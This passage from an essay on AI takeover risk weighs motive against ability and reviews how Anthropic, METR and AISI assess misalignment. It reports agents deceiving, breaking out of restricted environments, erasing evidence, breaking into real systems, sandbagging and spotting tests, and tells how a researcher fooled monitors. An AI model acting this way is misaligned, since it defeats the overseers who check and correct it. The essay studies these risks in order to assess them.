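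The same commenter pressed this point with two deliberately extreme examples. In one, AIs invent an ideology so persuasive that people voluntarily starve to feed a growing robot economy. In the other, AIs get politicians to legalize the heat from self-replicating factories, and the factories spread across the sea floor until they boil the oceans. Barnett replied that he would call the second case violent and unlawful, but conceded that his argument doesn't address a peaceful takeover in which people voluntarily and gradually hand control to AIs.

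*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how that could happen without any AI scheming or seizing power. Companies adopt AI because their competitors do, and states adopt it for strategic advantage. Influence in one area then helps win influence in others, as when AI companies use their wealth to resist regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that those who don't prioritize gaining power are likely to lose influence to those who do. Competition can therefore concentrate power even if most competitors never wanted to rule anyone. Barnett's objection is strong against a violent uprising but much weaker against disempowerment.

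### Stealing, taxing and trading

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks whether even an unstoppable AI that cared nothing for people would take everything they had. He imagines that it wants zinc, which people own, and considers four situations that get steadily worse for them:

1. If people can credibly punish theft, the AI buys the zinc.
2. If they can't punish it but can move to the territory of a rival AI, it takes only a little, so that they stay.
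3. If they can't leave either, it taxes them, so that they have a reason to keep producing.
4. If the AI has only one chance to take zinc, people can refuse to produce more than they need for themselves. The AI then has to pay in advance to get more.

Except in the first case, the good outcome requires patience. In the third, let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything once, *s* the smaller amount it can take in each later period from people who have stopped trying, and *T* the tax it could collect every period. If *δ* is the value it places on the next period relative to the current one, it prefers taxing when

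*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With illustrative values of 100 for *S*, 10 for *s* and 40 for *T*, the AI taxes if *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers suggest to discourage power-seeking, could make a powerful AI more destructive.

The argument depends on people producing something the AI wants. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at every task still gains by leaving some tasks to others. An AI might prefer to design starships and let people mine zinc. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people's work would be worth as much as the land and energy they need. After tractors arrived, farmers could still have used horses, but they stopped keeping most of them because the horses' work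 was worth less than their feed. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm it did, but it's hard to see what they would pay it with.

Patience can also make an AI more likely to take control. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that a sufficiently far-sighted misaligned agent will confront humans, whatever finite loss that involves, if it would otherwise face a fixed risk of shutdown. For example, an agent might earn 1 point a year, face a 10% chance of shutdown each year, and be able to end that risk for good by giving up 20 points to confront humans. If it values each year at 90% of the one before, ending the risk is worth only about 5 points to it, so it leaves people alone. At 99%, ending the risk is worth about 91 points, so it attacks.

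Patience could lead an AI to seize power and then keep its subjects productive. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also applies to slavery: a patient slave owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased output. Living under such an AI would be far better than extinction, but Karnofsky would still count it as defeat.

### Harm as a side effect

An AI could also destroy people without weighing up a takeover at all. The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, introduce the term "prepotent" for AI whose deployment would have two effects:

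- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of people could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone agreed that it should end.

Such an AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent or hostile. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that kills a large animal by breaking down its cells to make more copies of itself. The virus can do this without being smarter than the animal or hostile to it, as long as it gets past the immune system. Similarly, AI systems that copied themselves and used up resources faster than people could respond would be prepotent. An AI might also be prepotent if it could outdo the world's scientists and engineers, or persuade nations to give up control of their resources.

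Critch and Krueger argue that human life is fragile. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and a narrow range of temperature and pressure, while machines can work on Mars or at the bottom of the sea. Most large changes to the Earth would remove at least one of the things people need, so an unstoppable transformation is likely to be deadly unless somebody takes care to make it safe. This argument doesn't rely on instrumental convergence, which Critch and Krueger avoid because it seems to assume that AI behaves roughly like a rational agent.

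The argument gives a good reason to fear an uncontrolled transformation, but its conclusion depends on how carefully people choose the AI. Critch and Krueger accept that greater care would reduce the danger but leave open how much would be enough. They also ask why anyone should build prepotent AI when other kinds could be highly beneficial.

Developers might create a prepotent AI system by accident. In one scenario, one group deploys a powerful system that lacks some crucial skill, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The first system learns the algorithm and becomes prepotent, though neither group intended this.

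Critch and Krueger count an AI as prepotent only if it would transform the Earth once deployed, so the ability to do so is not enough. A system able to cover the planet with factories isn't prepotent if it would only ever use that skill to answer questions about factories. Their definition of the danger doesn't require the AI to be hostile, but it still relies on a claim about what the AI would do.

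Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none of the extinction scenarios his team studied at RAND could happen by accident. This seems to contradict Critch and Krueger, but the two views are compatible because Vermeer's team assumed that people could still respond to a disaster, while Critch and Krueger start from a process that nobody can stop.

### When people supply the motive

In Karnofsky's argument, the goal of defeating humanity could come from the AI itself or from a person. He summarizes the argument on Cold Takes as the claim that AI could bring down civilization if, "for whatever reason", it "were pointed toward that goal".

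Some people have wanted mass death but lacked the means. In 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader preached a coming apocalypse, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. They had trained chemists and plenty of money, but killed fewer than 20 people. A cult with obedient AI scientists might do far more harm. Human history provides the evidence about motive in such a case, and it is easier to study than the aims of machines that don't yet exist.

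Far more people have wanted to rule than to exterminate. A dictator could use AI soldiers and police to control everyone else without depending on human troops, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Most of humanity would lose control of its future, though the winner would be human. Whether this counts as AI defeating humanity depends partly on how defeat is defined. It doesn't quite fit Karnofsky's description of everyone being killed, enslaved or contained, since the dictator would be free.

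Human direction would also solve the problem of explaining why the many AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would share one goal. Millions of copies would work together if they all obeyed the same owner. But rival owners would have obedient AIs too, so one person could win only with a large lead or a weapon that is much easier to use than to stop.

Making AI more obedient could make this danger worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* describes a trade-off between the two risks, since a system that reliably does what its user wants is also useful to a user with terrible aims. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that harmful human use can begin with a system working as intended. A report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, includes among such dangers a war in which people use aligned AIs and cause destruction on the scale of extinction, which could happen even if nobody fighting wanted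 everyone dead.

### Which versions are independent of motive

The argument from easy takeover depends on the AI's motives. It assumes less ambition than other versions do, but the AI must still care about outcomes over a long enough period, prefer ruling the world to its best alternative, and have no inhibition that rules out every route to takeover.

An AI could harm people as a side effect without being hostile to them. If it is something like a virus, which spreads without plans or goals, it could do so with no motive at all. But if it makes plans, its indifference matters, because an AI that cared enough about people would notice if its activities were lowering the oxygen level, and would change course.

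If a person orders an AI to attack humanity, the AI needs no ambitions of its own, but it does have to carry out the order. An AI that refused to help with mass murder would prevent this kind of catastrophe, so its values still matter. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone, human or AI, to seek conquest, though it depends on what companies, governments and voters want from AI.

If AIs were able to control people, that alone would count as domination in Pettit's sense. Every other outcome also depends on how AIs or people behave. For those outcomes, the earlier formula should use the chance that something sets a disaster in motion instead of the chance of an attempt. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI's own ambition, a human order and an unstoppable side effect each had an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one did would be about 14%. Someone who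 considered only an AI's own ambition would miss nearly two thirds of that danger, but each 5% would need its own evidence.

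## How safety assessments use ability and motive today

When AI companies and the people who check their work assess existing models, they usually start with ability, as Karnofsky does. He argues that AI could defeat humanity, whereas they hope to find that a model can't cause a catastrophe, because then they don't need to determine its motives. If they find that it could, they still don't know whether it would.

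An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe because it can't cause the harm, whatever its motives. A model that can't keep track of a plan for more than a day can't run a secret operation for a month, even if its goal were to rule the world. In the earlier formula for the chance of defeat, one factor near zero is enough to bring the whole chance near zero.

Ability is also easier to test than motive. Evaluators can set a hard task and see whether the model finishes it. Success is nearly conclusive evidence of ability, but failure can have several causes. The evaluators may have given poor instructions or the wrong tools, or the model may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. So even an inability argument makes a small assumption about motive, which is that the model was trying. That assumption is safest for weak models, which probably couldn't fail convincingly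 across many tests.

### Capability thresholds

Company safety policies turn the inability argument into a rule. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger precautions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explained that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had so far come into force mainly because of human misuse, and that its commitments on misalignment were for future models that passed a capability threshold. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, was one of the report's four writers.

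The rule makes sense only if the inability argument is sound. Below the threshold, a company can leave a model's motives largely unexamined because the model couldn't do much harm even if they were bad.

Thresholds work differently for misuse than for misalignment. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company can assume that somebody wants one, as Aum Shinrikyo did, so passing the threshold is nearly enough to justify strong precautions. With misalignment, the motive would have to come from the model itself, so passing the threshold mostly means that the company now has to study the model's motives.

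Developers need to set thresholds below the level of real danger, because tests are imprecise and a stronger model may be only months away. A model can therefore cross a threshold while the risk is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced AI for catastrophic risks, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July 2026 was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

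Automated research matters here because it reduces how long every other inability argument will hold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At double the pace, a dangerous ability that would have been a year away is six months away. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers speed up. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

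Evaluators are also running out of tests that models fail. A blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes the company's admission that its best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models score too well for the results to show much about their limits. METR (2026) had the same problem in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5, then a new Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use those tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

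METR still judged Mythos 5 likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR also had some information from Anthropic suggesting that progress was roughly on trend. These are sensible grounds, but relying on them takes more judgement from evaluators than pointing to tasks the model plainly couldn't do.

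Crossing a threshold also has to change what a company does. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, a company could continue even after its inability argument had failed and it had no good evidence about motive to replace it.

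### Anthropic's case, and METR's reason for accepting it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good example of how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Its case on misalignment has eight claims, of which these six do most of the work:

| Anthropic's claim | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Ability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Motive |
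| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely | Motive |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Motive |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Safeguards |

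Covert capabilities are, roughly, the skills to do harm without anyone noticing. Claim 1 is an inability argument, and if it is true, the rest of the table matters much less. If it is false, the case depends heavily on Claim 3, because Anthropic is only moderately confident that its safeguards could handle a thoroughly misaligned model if nobody knew it was misaligned.

The company rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Its previous rating had been very low.

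Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They described the case as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

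In the table's terms, METR relied on the first row and had serious doubts about the others. Its agreement could therefore lapse if a new model had exactly the same aims but was better at acting covertly.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a more basic worry than disagreement about a rating, because a low rating is reassuring only to someone who trusts the methods to detect a higher risk.

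Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of the review's conclusions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". After a year of rapid progress, limited capability was still the main reason for reassurance. In between, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. An evaluator can accept that a risk is low and still reject the argument for it, a distinction that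 is easy to miss when a company quotes the rating.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's broadest study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), separately assesses AI agents' means, motive and opportunity: what harmful actions they could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether an attempt could get past the safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

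The study concerns "rogue deployments", which are sets of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

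This finding is relevant to Karnofsky's scenario, in which hostile AIs need somewhere safe from shutdown before their numbers can grow. In early 2026, agents might have been able to start such a base but not to keep it from being shut down. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, so the finding is a poor guide to the models of December.

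A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a rogue model and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes and brainstorming, which matters because a model has to do much of its planning in writing. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) identifies him as David Rein and reports that he found the models "comically bad" at key parts of the process. The weaknesses he exploited were real, and much of the protection came from the models' incompetence.

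The companies had some influence over what the public learned. Any of them could have silently left the exercise before approving the release of its information. METR also admits that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but says it stands by its conclusions.

On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to finish the task or appear to finish it. These included breaking out of restricted environments and erasing evidence. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

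An agent that cheats to finish a coding task is closer to Carlsmith's agent with ten minutes to work than to one planning a conquest, because its aims appear to end with the task. But if it has learned to hide evidence, that skill would also be useful for a larger aim such as conquest.

The absence of power-seeking is also hard to interpret, because METR found the same agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. In a forum discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one participant suggested that inability was the most likely explanation for some of the good behaviour attributed to current models. As with the nuclear powers, a weak model's restraint is little evidence of what it would do if it could expect to win, so evaluators who rely on inability today can't assume that they are gathering evidence of good motives for later.

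### The evidence on motive

Once a company can no longer claim that its models are incapable of seizing control, its safety assessment has to rely on evidence about motives and safeguards. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent", and calls even that generous. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's aims or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks. METR put little weight on such benchmarks in its own assessment.

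Anthropic gives four separate arguments for its Claim 3, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training its current models received, and tests of those models. It judges unknown, pervasive misalignment to be "unlikely" based on two of these arguments and only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, but concludes that it is "very unlikely".

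Combining weaker arguments into a stronger one is legitimate if they can't all fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of hidden misalignment start at even and each argument divides them by four. Four independent arguments reduce the odds to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%. But if the same deception by the models, old and new, could have undermined all four, together they reduce the odds only as much as one argument would, and the probability is 20%.

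Behaviour outside tests should be better evidence than behaviour in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

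Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so they shouldn't be read as a rate of one break-in per 120 million attempts, and they reveal little about what a model would do if it had the opportunity. The four cases are also ambiguous, because a model that believes it is attacking a mock-up may not want to harm anyone. In Mowshowitz, Calvin also complains that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter, and Amodei agrees that the company could have handled this better. Whatever the models' aims were, they broke into the systems of four real organizations, and a harmless motive would not have limited the damage.

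### Models that suspect a test

Those incidents involved models that mistook real situations for tests. Evaluators worry more about the opposite problem, a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and raised the concern that the model's awareness of being evaluated weakened the company's alignment assessment.

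By the end of the year, such suspicion was nearly universal in at least one set of tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The figure counts cases in which the model considered the possibility that a scenario was artificial. It doesn't measure how often the model was sure of this or behaved better because of it. Both a careful model with excellent motives and a dangerous one waiting for an opportunity to do harm might notice that a scenario looked artificial.

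Suppose evaluators start with a 10% suspicion that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and suppose a safe model passes every test. If a dangerous model recognizes every test and behaves well, it passes them all too, so the suspicion should stay at 10% even after a thousand clean results. If it fails to recognize 4% of the tests, at random, and always misbehaves in those, 100 clean results should cut the suspicion to about 0.2%. A few convincing tests therefore provide more evidence than any number of tests the model recognizes. But convincing tests also have to give the model a reason to misbehave, and the scenarios with the most at stake may be the easiest to recognize as artificial.

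Evaluators can get around some of this by reading what a model writes while it reasons. In early 2026 METR thought this was likely to work, because the most advanced models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. The method depends on developers not training models to make their reasoning look good. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights Anthropic's disclosure that its training had put grading pressure on models' reasoning, in his words "quite a lot".

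In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems was likely to change. It concluded that the foundations of this ability would probably erode without intervention. AISI has since tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.
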